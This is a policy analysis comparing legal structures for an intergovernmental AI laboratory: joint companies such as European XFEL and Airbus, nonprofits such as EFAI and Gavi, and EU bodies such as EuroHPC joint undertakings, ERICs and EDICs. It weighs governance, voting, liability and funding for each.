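Under the convention, European XFEL remains a company, without the broad immunities of an international organisation. It is subject to German rules on value added tax, and its Council's decisions on safety, permits and the environment must comply with German law. The company lacks some of what CERN has, but the governments are still bound to fund it, which is the feature CERN's supporters value most.

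European XFEL is therefore good evidence for a company backed by a short treaty, but weaker evidence for one without a treaty. The five states in the example could write their payments into a shareholders' agreement, but if only their agencies signed it, it would not bind the governments. The states could reduce the risk of missed payments by paying several years' contributions in advance.

### Other joint companies

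FAIR, a particle accelerator centre in Darmstadt, has a structure much like European XFEL's. Nine countries signed its convention in 2010, and another German national laboratory, GSI, is the largest shareholder. India takes part through a research institute in Kolkata, so such a company can include countries outside Europe.

Two older research centres in Grenoble are civil companies (*sociétés civiles*), a French legal form for non-commercial activities. The Institut Laue-Langevin, which runs a reactor that produces neutrons for experiments, began in 1967 as a French-German project. Britain joined as the third equal partner in the 1970s. Other countries pay for access as "scientific members" without owning shares. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), an X-ray source whose founders signed a convention in 1988, has more owners and no majority shareholder. Some smaller countries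 hold their stakes through consortia, one for Belgium and the Netherlands and another for the Nordic countries.

Airbus started in a looser form. In 1970 France's state-owned Aérospatiale and a German group, Deutsche Airbus, created Airbus Industrie as an economic interest grouping (*groupement d'intérêt économique*). France had introduced this legal form in 1967 for firms that wanted to run part of their business together but otherwise stay separate. The Spanish manufacturer CASA joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. The French and German partners then held 37.9% each, the British 20% and the Spanish 4.2%.

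These forms differ most in what happens if the body cannot pay its debts:

| Body | Legal form | Owners' liability for its debts |
|---|---|---|
| European XFEL, FAIR | German GmbH | Limited to the capital they agreed to put in |
| ESRF, Institut Laue-Langevin | French civil company | Unlimited, but divided in proportion to their shares |
| Airbus Industrie, 1970–2001 | French economic interest grouping | Each member liable for the whole debt, unless a creditor agreed otherwise |

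Suppose an AI company collapsed owing €5 billion for chips and electricity. An owner with 10% of a GmbH would lose only its investment. In a civil company, the same owner could owe a further €500 million. In an economic interest grouping, creditors could pursue it for all €5 billion, and it would then have to recover the other owners' shares from them. Suppliers would prefer the last arrangement, but finance ministries would probably insist on limited liability.

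### "An Airbus for AI"

The main proposal to apply this history to AI is *Airbus for AI*, a policy brief by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025). It recommends that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom combine their existing efforts in a "Public AI Company", which would build frontier models and sell access to them.

Each country would take part through at least one national entity. This could be a private company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new public-private partnership. The entities would jointly train the underlying models, share computers and experts, and market one product under a common brand. Each entity would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these entities to national airlines, which buy aircraft from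 a common manufacturer but own and operate them separately.

Supporters of a company owned by several states think other public projects have the wrong incentives. National laboratories have powerful computers but lack risk capital and people who know how to develop products. Research consortia divide a fixed pot of money among partners with different agendas. Private national champions struggle to raise enough capital or sell abroad, and an American or Chinese firm may buy them. A joint company could pool the resources of all these bodies and let its managers make decisions "based on customer needs, not political favor".

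The brief is much less definite about ownership. Governments might take shares, promise to buy the company's services, or give the national entities special access to public data and computers. For the structure, the brief suggests an Airbus-style merger, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation or, most likely, a custom design. It does not settle how many votes each partner would have, or who would pay if the company needed more money. The five states in the example would probably spend most of their negotiations on these questions.

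The proposed start is a team of ten, which could build a first product from existing open models in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. This is sensible, but two laboratories could do it under a simple contract. They would need a joint company only when they wanted to buy expensive hardware or own a model together.

### How far the Airbus comparison carries

The comparison with Airbus is strongest on the problem Airbus was created to solve. In the 1960s, European manufacturers were each too small to compete with Boeing, and developing a new airliner could ruin a company. Governments helped bring the manufacturers together and shared the financial risk. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), a short web version of the proposal, says Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer.

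But the comparison is with a single success. Britain and France also built Concorde together under a 1962 treaty, and it failed commercially. Tan and colleagues themselves warn of politically driven projects such as Gaia-X (Europe's attempt at a shared cloud) and Northvolt (a Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt).

Early Airbus was also a different kind of body from European XFEL. Its members were manufacturers, only some of them state-owned, and governments supported it largely by lending these manufacturers money for new aircraft. The partners built sections of each plane in their own factories and sold them to the grouping. As both an owner and a supplier, each partner had a reason to hide its true costs from the others. By 2001 the partners had replaced the grouping with an ordinary company.

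This division of labour would be hard to copy for AI. Britain could make the wings and Germany much of the fuselage, and every government could point to jobs at home. The main training run of an AI model is harder to divide. Partners could each take a stage, with one country preparing data and another testing the finished model, but the most expensive computers would probably still go to a few sites. Tan and colleagues advise against permanent national quotas, which makes commercial sense but removes one of the things that kept governments committed to Airbus.

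The customers also differ. Airliners had few buyers, many of them national airlines that governments could influence, whereas AI services have hundreds of millions of users who can easily switch supplier. The brief therefore concludes that governments will have to concentrate on supplying computers, talent and models. This is hard to reconcile with its advice elsewhere that governments promise to buy the company's services in advance. Such promises could still help if they covered the governments' own use, but they would not persuade other customers to buy.

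The biggest difference between Airbus and a state-owned AI company is the time each has to recover its investment. Airbus's first aircraft entered service in 1974, four years after the grouping began, and Airbus then took decades to catch up with Boeing. Aircraft designs stay in production long enough for a patient owner to recover its money. AI developers release new models every few months, and companies can build on open models that are free to download. A late entrant to AI can therefore start more cheaply than Airbus did, but it has far less time to earn back the cost of each model. Governments that bought shares in such a company would have to be ready to invest repeatedly before knowing whether the previous round had paid off.

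## The case for a nonprofit company or foundation

A nonprofit's funders have no claim on its profits, so it does not have to earn back their investment before newer models overtake its own. Supporters argue that this lets its researchers spend years on ideas that may never sell. Supporters also expect governments, charities and companies to share a laboratory more easily if none of them can profit at the others' expense.

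### Who controls a nonprofit

A nonprofit can earn more than it spends, despite the ban on distributing profits. It can sell computing time, license software and pay its scientists competitive salaries, as long as any surplus goes back into its work. The founders normally name another nonprofit, or a type of nonprofit, to receive the remaining assets if the body closes. Otherwise, the members could get round the ban by closing the body and dividing up its assets.

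The members of an association control it through a general assembly, which elects the board, approves the accounts and can change the statutes. Under Swiss law, a few founders can create one simply by adopting written statutes. Each member normally has one vote, can resign with six months' notice, and does not have to accept a change of purpose. A state that joins, directly or through a research agency, has as much influence as any other member unless the statutes give it more.

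A company limited by guarantee, a form common in Britain and Ireland, has members but usually no shares. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes. Directors run the company, but in Britain the members can dismiss a director by a simple majority and change the articles of association with 75% of the votes cast. To make it a nonprofit, the founders have to write a ban on distributing profits into the articles, because the legal form does not impose one. From 2011, research organisations from several countries used such a company to plan the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope, until a treaty organisation took over.

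A foundation has no members. The founders give it assets, define its purpose in a deed and decide how it will choose its board, which then runs it. A government has a say only if the deed lets it appoint board members, or if it attaches conditions to its grants. A government that starts contributing ten years later has no automatic right to a seat. And a ministry can't simply give orders to an official it has placed on a board, since directors generally have a legal duty to act in the organization's interests.

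Founders can protect the purpose by requiring a very large majority, or the consent of a named member, to change certain clauses. A charitable company in England also needs permission from the Charity Commission, the regulator, to change its charitable objects. In Switzerland, a public authority checks that a foundation spends its assets on its stated purpose, and the board cannot rewrite that purpose alone. The founders can reserve a right to request a new purpose, but they must wait at least ten years before doing so.

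A deed that committed a laboratory to one kind of model could, within ten years, leave it working on a method that other laboratories had abandoned. Founders can avoid this by defining the purpose broadly, but that gives the board more freedom to pursue work the founders never intended.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven governments and the European Commission launched EFAI in December 2026. It is the largest current attempt by governments to set up a nonprofit AI laboratory together, and it is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews reports €800 million in private commitments, an average of €160 million a year. Telecompaper reports a total of more than €1 billion, but it is unclear whether this includes the value of the computing time that the governments are pooling.

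Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts the computing time at 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. This is the only figure for the computing time, and it is less certain than the others because the source is an AI-written summary of an article on the French site FrenchWeb. Supplying that many hours would take about 11,400 chips running day and night, roughly a ninth of the number that one of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the time would be worth $200 million a year, which is more than the private partners' average yearly contribution.

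That is still modest by the standards of leading AI companies. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million, which would buy 240 million hours at the same assumed price. EFAI would need well over two years of its whole allowance to match that one training run from 2025. Its plans make more sense as a search for different methods. According to Le Fil IA, the laboratory will study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world, which learn to predict how objects and surroundings behave.

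EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the initiative's funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. Its early research priorities were agents, physical AI, world models and reinforcement learning. In March, the Commission was still recruiting experts to help shape the project (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). If EFAI is the same project, it launched at least eight months late, even though it did not require a treaty.

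The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, argued for the earlier plan in *Frontier AI initiative*. It said a public-private nonprofit can take on risky research that commercial laboratories have less reason to attempt, since competitors and the rivalry between the United States and China press them to "release or perish". A nonprofit could work on making models more reliable and easier to understand, then hand promising results to new companies once private investors were willing to fund them.

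This argument is good for a research laboratory of EFAI's size, but weaker for one that hopes to train the most capable models itself. CFG wants enough money to scale up breakthroughs as well as make them, and cites estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. EFAI's private money, spread over five years, falls far short of that. To have a successful method tested at full scale, EFAI would probably have to pass it on to a company or raise much more money.

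CFG also recommends that the laboratory direct computing time and money to the most promising projects, and suggests that teams of mixed nationalities would make it easier to move resources between projects. It says the board should include both technical and political members and should not decide by consensus. EFAI already has an advisory committee, though advisers normally recommend rather than decide. Its members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

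The founders appear not to have settled, or at least not to have announced, several points that will determine who controls EFAI:

- Legal form. "Nonprofit" could mean an association, a company or a foundation, so it is not yet clear whether the seven governments will be able to dismiss the board.
- Seat. The choice of country decides which nonprofit law, tax rules and public supervisor apply.
- Votes. The partners could give each government one vote, weight votes by contribution, or give private funders seats of their own. If votes follow contributions, they must first agree on what an hour of public computing time is worth.
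- Ownership of results. The founders have to decide who owns new models and software, who may use them, and on what terms.

Ownership of results may be the hardest of these, because private partners are providing hundreds of millions of euros to a body that cannot pay them dividends. They could still benefit through early access, licences or shares in start-ups. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the seven countries' collaboration as a way to foster European start-ups, and the earlier plan also included spin-out companies. If EFAI sold its discoveries too cheaply to its partners' companies, those partners would profit from publicly supported research without breaking the ban on distributing profits. EU state aid rules limit such transfers, but the founders would be wise to agree on a licensing policy before EFAI produces its first valuable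 result.

Secrecy could also cause conflict. Le Fil IA describes an open laboratory, while CFG wanted the earlier initiative to carry out sensitive research behind strong security, because foreign governments and competitors would try to steal it. A laboratory can publish most of its work and keep some of it secret, but someone has to decide which results are too dangerous or too valuable to release, and the governments and the companies may well disagree.

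### How governments share a board with others

Governments have long sat beside companies and charities on the boards of two Swiss global health foundations. Gavi, founded in 2000, pays for vaccines in poorer countries. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The table shows how each board has traditionally divided its votes.

| Group | Votes at Gavi | Votes at the Global Fund |
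|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Governments of developing countries | 5 | 7 |
| World Health Organization, UNICEF and World Bank | 3 | 0 |
| Private foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 2 | 1 |
| Civil society and affected communities | 1 | 3 |
| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |

Governments hold only ten of the 27 votes at Gavi, so they cannot carry a decision without other members' votes. The nine independent members sit as individuals and represent no funder or recipient. Vaccine manufacturers have two seats even though Gavi buys vaccines, so directors must withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. An AI laboratory that gave seats to chip suppliers or model developers would need the same rule and would probably have to apply it often.

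The Global Fund instead protects both sides by dividing its board's votes between two groups of ten. One group represents donor governments, private foundations and companies, and the other represents developing countries and civil society. When the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes in each group. With everyone present, that means at least seven votes in each, so any four members of either group can block a proposal. A country that contributes no money therefore has real power, which it would not have in a company where votes are proportional to capital.

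An AI body could use this design if it wanted poorer countries to take part. Governments and companies that supplied money and computers would form one group, and countries and researchers that mainly used the results would form the other. The design would suit the sharing of computing time, where users know best what they need, but it would suit model training less well, because a laboratory competing with private companies cannot wait for two groups to agree on every large experiment. The board would have to set only the budget and broad priorities and leave the research to the managers.

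Neither foundation is purely private in practice. Both rely on governments to renew their pledges every few years, and the Global Fund has obtained immunities similar to those of a treaty organisation. The two foundations are better evidence that governments will accept seats on a foundation's board than that a foundation can operate without governments.

### An interim institution paid for by philanthropy

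Charitable foundations could also create an international AI body before governments agree on one. Harris and Deb (2024) propose this in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Harris, a former research manager at Meta, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Deb is a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation.

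The argument for a nonprofit company or foundation starts with the weakness of national regulation. AI companies can leave a country that regulates them, or threaten to, so governments need to act together. But legislatures work more slowly than AI developers, a mismatch known as the pacing problem, and governments could take years or decades to agree on a stable intergovernmental body. US presidents can act faster by executive order, but their successors can revoke those orders, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

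Foundations do not need a legislature's approval to spend their money, and they can afford to lose some of it on a failed experiment. Harris and Deb therefore want them to fund an institution that starts work at once, instead of paying for more studies of possible designs. The institution would bring together governments that are writing potentially incompatible rules, develop good practices and norms, gather technical, legal and social science experts, and publish what it learned along the way.

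One of the paper's examples suggests that a market as large as the EU can sometimes regulate without an interim institution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to withdraw the company's products from Europe over a proposed rule on copyright disclosure, but backed down after the European commissioner Thierry Breton called his bluff. The case for an interim institution is stronger for smaller countries, which have fewer experts of their own and which a company can more easily afford to leave.

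Foundations could pay for such an institution, but it would take a large part of what they have been spending on AI governance and policy. Harris and Deb estimate that US private foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with about a third going to governance and policy. That third, some $17 million a year, would cover a secretariat and a staff of experts but fall far short of the cost of a frontier laboratory.

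The proposal's main limitation is that a privately founded institution could convene governments and draft rules but could not legally require any government or developer to follow them. Some private bodies have still gained real authority, such as ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, and the IFRS Foundation, whose standards companies use in their accounts. The founders of an interim body should also put a closing date in its statutes and require a new decision to continue past it, because its staff and funders might want it to survive even after governments had created a successor.

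### Current AI

Current AI, a nonprofit partnership founded at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, put into practice the idea of starting with philanthropic money, though for a different purpose. It began with $400 million in commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included the French government, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Google and Salesforce. Germany, Kenya and Chile were among the other governments that supported the launch. Martin Tisné, who led its creation, heads the AI Collaborative, which, like Deb's employer, belongs to the Omidyar group of philanthropic bodies. Ayah Bdeir became chief executive later in 2025.

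Current AI supports public-interest AI, including open datasets, open-source tools and ways to check how AI systems affect people. It does not set rules for governments or compete to train frontier models. It launched with commitments for 16% of its funding target and had to raise the rest later.

Current AI's quick start is encouraging for supporters of the nonprofit form, but giving grants is easier than running a joint laboratory. If Kenya and Google disagree about priorities, Current AI can fund a project for each. EFAI's partners will have to share the same computers, so computing time that one team uses is unavailable to the others.

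### Whom the board answers to

The most common objection to nonprofits is that their boards answer to donors or to nobody. Gavi's history supports the first claim. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million in 1999 to help start the organisation and has a permanent seat on its board. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi until it changed its approach to vaccine safety. A large donor can put pressure on a board by withholding its next payment, even without winning a vote.

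A large endowment would protect a foundation from that pressure, but it could make the directors less accountable. If they also choose their own successors, no member or voter can remove them. The public supervisor can step in if they misuse the money or depart from the foundation's purpose, but it won't usually ask whether they chose the right research.

OpenAI's history shows that even a board that answers to no owners may have little independence. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise capital. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days and most of the directors left. The board could not enforce its decision against the people who supplied the labour and the computers.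 Under a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board but held only about 26% of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before the restructuring, so public supervision had some effect.

Supporters reply that the founders can give board seats to the people whom the work affects, as the Global Fund does, and require the board to publish its decisions and accounts. Governments can also pay in yearly instalments, each conditional on an audit. They add that the objection partly applies to treaty organisations too, because these answer to the governments that fund them, and the public has only indirect influence over those governments' delegates.

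These replies are fairly convincing for a research laboratory, because if its board chooses badly, most of the loss falls on the funders, who can stop paying. They are less convincing for a body that writes rules for developers or users with no seat on its board. They also work better for an association or a company limited by guarantee, where member governments can dismiss a failing board, than for a foundation, where governments can do so only if the founders wrote that power into the deed. A membership body would therefore give the seven governments more control over EFAI, but they would have to decide whether the companies that supply so much of the money should also become voting members.

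## The case for using bodies that EU law already provides

The founders of a nonprofit have to write most of its rules themselves, including who votes and who owns the results. EU governments can instead use one of three types of body that already have many of these rules set by EU law: the joint undertaking, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) and the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). None needs a new treaty, because the EU's existing treaties provide for all three. Supporters argue that a joint AI laboratory could gain legal standing across the EU, tax exemptions and a share of the EU budget within months, while a treaty organisation would take years to set up.

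### Three ready-made bodies

A joint undertaking carries out part of the EU's research programme. To create one, the Commission proposes a regulation, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, which normally means at least 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. A government that opposes the project can therefore lose the vote, but it doesn't have to take part. The EU is a member, represented by the Commission.

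ERICs date from a 2009 regulation on research facilities. The founding states send draft statutes to the Commission, which checks them and adopts a decision creating the body. The European Spallation Source, a neutron source under construction in Lund, Sweden, has been an ERIC since 2015. An ERIC may earn some money from related commercial work, but its main task must be non-economic.

EDICs are newer than ERICs, and the procedure for setting them up is modelled on the one for ERICs. A 2022 decision on digital policy introduced them so that groups of member states could build digital infrastructure together. One of the first, the Alliance for Language Technologies, has its seat in France and pools data and tools for language models in European languages.

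The associated countries in the table are countries outside the EU, such as Norway, that pay to take part in an EU programme, usually Horizon Europe.

| | Joint undertaking | ERIC | EDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Council regulation, on a proposal from the Commission | Commission decision, on an application from the founding states | Commission decision, on an application from the founding states |
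| Members | The EU, participating states, often industry associations | States and intergovernmental organisations, including at least one EU state and two more EU or associated countries | At least three EU states; the statutes may admit others, including companies |
| Voting | Set by the regulation; the EU often holds half the votes | Set by the statutes; EU and associated countries together must hold a majority | Set by the statutes; EU states must hold a majority |
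| Members' liability for debts | Limited to their contributions | Limited to their contributions, unless the statutes add more | Limited to their contributions, unless the statutes add more |
| Tax | The EU's own privileges, including exemption from direct taxes | Exempt from value added tax (VAT) and excise duty, within limits the members agree | The same exemptions, if the host state recognises it as an international body |
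| Non-EU states | Can take part if associated with the relevant EU programme | Can be full members; an associated country can host the seat | Can take part if the statutes allow, but only as a minority |

The tax exemptions could save an AI laboratory a lot of money, because most of its early spending would go on hardware. At a VAT rate of 20%, a body that could not reclaim the tax would pay an extra €200 million on €1 billion of chips. European XFEL has no such general exemption because it is an ordinary German company.

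ERICs and EDICs also suit a small coalition, because three governments can start one without a Council vote. The Commission normally has no vote in an EDIC, although it can veto decisions about work it funds directly. Neither form brings EU money automatically, and the members usually pay most of the costs. A joint undertaking is harder to create, but the EU is a paying member from the start.

### Why the Centre for Future Generations chose the joint undertaking

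Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, make the most detailed case for using one of these forms. Their report for CFG, the think tank that also argued for a European frontier AI laboratory, proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would run some research teams itself and pay outside teams to do the rest. They set seven legal requirements. The institution must be able to:

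- hire freely and pay enough to attract top researchers;
- accept money from the Commission, national governments and companies;
- develop commercial applications as well as do research;
- share products, revenue and other benefits among its public and private contributors;
- stay under public control while working with companies;
- admit like-minded countries outside the EU as full members;
- start soon after someone formally proposes it.

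CFG asked The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that works on public-interest law and lobbying, to compare six existing models against its needs. Two were intergovernmental organisations, CERN and Euratom (the European nuclear energy community). Three came from EU law: the European Research Council (which awards research grants), EuroHPC (the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputing) and ERICs. The last was imec, a Belgian nonprofit that researches computer chips.

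The Good Lobby ranked the joint undertaking first, provided that the founders adapted it to AI. Joint undertakings exist for partnerships between governments and companies, so they can take money from both and support commercial work. They can also pay surplus revenue to their members if the governing board agrees, which a nonprofit cannot do. The founding regulation can limit the board to governments or give companies seats too, and countries outside the EU can join. EuroHPC's quick start suggested that the form could also meet the seventh requirement.

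Petropoulos and colleagues justify rejecting the other models less fully. They rule out a treaty organisation because founding one would take too long, and the European Research Council's form because it is not a separate legal entity and cannot do joint research with companies. They do not explain why they rejected ERICs or imec's form. ERICs are probably unsuitable for their purposes because their commercial activity is limited. Imec's form is harder to rule out, since a national nonprofit could meet most of the seven requirements and needs no Council regulation. Seven governments and the Commission later announced EFAI as a nonprofit.

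### A board with partly weighted votes

Petropoulos and colleagues would put a board of national political representatives in charge, one from each participating country. They prefer politicians to scientists or industry leaders because AI is already a political matter, and a board that only looked neutral would invite influence behind the scenes. The board would appoint and could replace the executive director, decide on new members, and approve major decisions to scale up or release models. It would stay out of daily management. The executive director would choose the other directors but would need the board's permission to add layers of management.

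Two groups of independent experts would advise the politicians. One would audit whether the institution was keeping to its mission, and the other would assess plans to scale up and release models.

Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The report leaves the formula to the founders. One possibility is to divide half the votes equally and half by investment. For the five states in the earlier example of a jointly owned company, this would change the balance as follows:

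| State | Share of investment | Votes by investment alone | Votes if half are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| E | 10% | 10% | 15% |

If major decisions again needed 75%, A could still block them alone. D and E, which could not block decisions together when votes were proportional to contributions, would now hold 30% between them and could do so. Neither B nor C would gain a veto of its own. Partial weighting therefore protects small contributors without a long list of decisions that need everyone's consent, though it also makes deadlock more likely.

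The Commission would have a small role in this design, perhaps with one additional seat, mainly to break ties. This differs sharply from how EuroHPC works.

### What EuroHPC's record shows

EuroHPC buys supercomputers with its participating states and gives researchers and companies access to them. By July 2026 it had deployed 12, including JUPITER in Germany, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). National computing centres host and operate the machines.

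Its governing board consists of the Commission, which casts the EU's votes, and one representative of each participating state. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The EU holds 50% of the votes and the states share the other 50%, which is split equally among them for general matters. A general decision needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members, so it can pass only with the support of the Commission and at least half the states.

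When the board decides on a particular supercomputer, the states split their half of the votes in proportion to their contributions to that machine. A country that pays 60% of the states' share would have 30% of all votes, enough to block a decision alone. This gives the governments that pay most a strong say over their own projects, as CFG would like, although the Commission always has a veto too.

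EuroHPC became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it in January 2018, which Petropoulos and colleagues call "an impressive timeline". That was fast for an EU body that needed a new regulation, but several governments had already signed a declaration on the project in March 2017, and the Commission ran EuroHPC's affairs until it became autonomous in September 2020. Its first supercomputer, Vega in Slovenia, opened in April 2021, more than three years after the proposal.

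Hiring has gone less well. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, examined EuroHPC's staffing in 2023. It found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, bringing its staff to 36, and had missed its target, according to a passage quoted by Petropoulos and colleagues. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative team and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. CFG's report attributes EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance, which the auditors do not mention in the quoted passage. A laboratory competing with AI companies for researchers would find hiring much harder than EuroHPC, which mainly buys and shares out computers.

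### Adding the gigafactories

EuroHPC's original task did not include large AI data centres. In June 2024, the Council amended EuroHPC's founding regulation so that it could build "AI factories", which are supercomputers suited to AI with support services for companies. The most advanced of these will have up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for mid-sized models, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The proposal, from July 2025, sought a second amendment to let EuroHPC support gigafactories, which would have at least three to four times as many processors. A new article would govern where the sites could be, which consortia could apply, how the EU and the states would share the public costs, and how much computing time the public would get.

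The Council adopted the amendment at the beginning of 2026, about six months later. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt an existing body to AI instead of founding a new one, but there was little scrutiny of whether the plan was sensible. The European Commission consulted governments and companies but carried out no impact assessment, saying that the change was very targeted and was the only way to keep a promise its president had made at the Paris AI summit.

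On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia to bid for up to seven AI gigafactory sites. The winning consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and some of its participating states will buy computing time from them. A gigafactory can occupy several sites and span more than one member state, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

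The call's headline figure is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public and €20 billion private, but most of this is not yet committed. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*, the EU can contribute at most €100 million to each of up to four smaller sites in a first phase and €400 million in a second. For each of up to three larger sites, the limits are €200 million and then €800 million. If all seven went ahead, the EU would pay up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and participating states would have to match it.

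| Source | Maximum or target | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Covered by the current EU budget, which runs to 2027 |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 |
| Participating states | About €5 billion | Depends on national budgets and on which sites win |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

The first row is consistent with Stan's (2026) report in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026) reports that Germany has since raised its funding for a gigafactory by about €200 million to €1 billion, just enough to match the EU's maximum for one of the larger sites. According to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*,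 France planned to contribute €100 million, which by itself would match only the first phase of a smaller site.

National pledges are also conditional. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call opened, says that a government owes nothing if no site in its country is selected, though it may choose to support a site elsewhere. Adding up the pledges would therefore overstate what the winning sites will receive.

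Private investors would have to cover much of the cost of each gigafactory. The Commission estimates that each one will cost at least €4–5 billion, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical article by the European digital policy group Open Future. With full EU and matching national funding, a larger site could get €2 billion of that from public money and a smaller one €1 billion. Because governments are paying for computing time, the consortium will probably have to borrow or raise much of the construction money first.

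Companies were enthusiastic about AI gigafactories when expressing interest cost them nothing. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025) counted proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, since bidders for big contracts often submit in the last few days.

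A second delay suggests trouble on the governments' side. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December, and the number of bids does not appear to be public yet. EuroHPC had planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Euronews gave the target as mid-2028, which the smaller sites now have little chance of meeting unless the evaluation is very quick.

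The gigafactories are therefore only a limited test of whether a joint undertaking could run an AI laboratory, because EuroHPC is acting as a large customer of privately led data centres. Its votes give governments control over the computing time they buy, but not over the consortia's other business or the models that other customers train there. The delays also came more from funding than from law. EU governments changed EuroHPC's legal mandate in six months, but some needed longer to find the money.

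### Three objections

Critics of the Commission's role can point to EuroHPC's voting rules. CAIRNE wants an AI laboratory that is independent of the Commission, but EuroHPC's board cannot approve anything the Commission opposes. Defenders can reply that the EU provides much of the funding and that someone has to answer for money from taxpayers in states that don't take part. The Commission also cannot pass a decision without half of the states. On the board CFG proposes, the Commission would only break ties, but only the Commission can propose the regulation needed to create that board, and it has little reason to offer EU money while giving up its veto. Governments that want more independence could found an EDIC and raise most of the funds themselves.

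Countries outside the EU have a stronger complaint. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, for both their researchers and their money, and point to Britain's entry into EuroHPC in 2024 as proof that outsiders can join. But under EuroHPC's rules, organisations from an associated country can take part only in activities linked to EU programmes that their country has joined. British users may get computing time at a gigafactory, but the sites must be in the EU. And even if Britain, Switzerland or Canada has paid as much as France, the Council can rewrite a joint undertaking's founding regulation without giving them a vote.

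The founders could soften this by giving outsiders votes in proportion to their contributions and by promising to consult them before any change to the regulation. Outsiders would have a stronger position in an ERIC, since associated countries count towards the required majority and can host the body. Norway hosts two ERICs, one for social science data and one for carbon capture research. But the EU would still control the law governing ERICs. Canada or Japan would probably accept that for a research facility, but would find it harder to accept for a laboratory whose models their governments depended on.

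The objection about staff concerns pay and the speed of hiring. EuroHPC's regulation applies the EU's staff rules, which fix salaries by grade and require formal recruitment procedures. Petropoulos and colleagues say that EuroHPC accepted restrictive hiring conditions voluntarily and that an AI institution should not do the same. They are right that Article 187 does not require these conditions, but EuroHPC's managers cannot waive rules that the Council wrote into the regulation. SESAR, the joint undertaking for air traffic management, is a discouraging precedent. It began in 2007 with its own employment contracts, and the Council placed its staff under the EU rules the following year.

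A partial solution is for another organisation to employ the scientists. National centres already run EuroHPC's supercomputers and hire staff under their own rules. A joint undertaking could similarly fund a laboratory at a national institute or nonprofit that is free to offer higher salaries. The joint undertaking would control the budget, but the researchers would work for managers appointed by the host organisation's board.

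## The case for a joint programme run by contract

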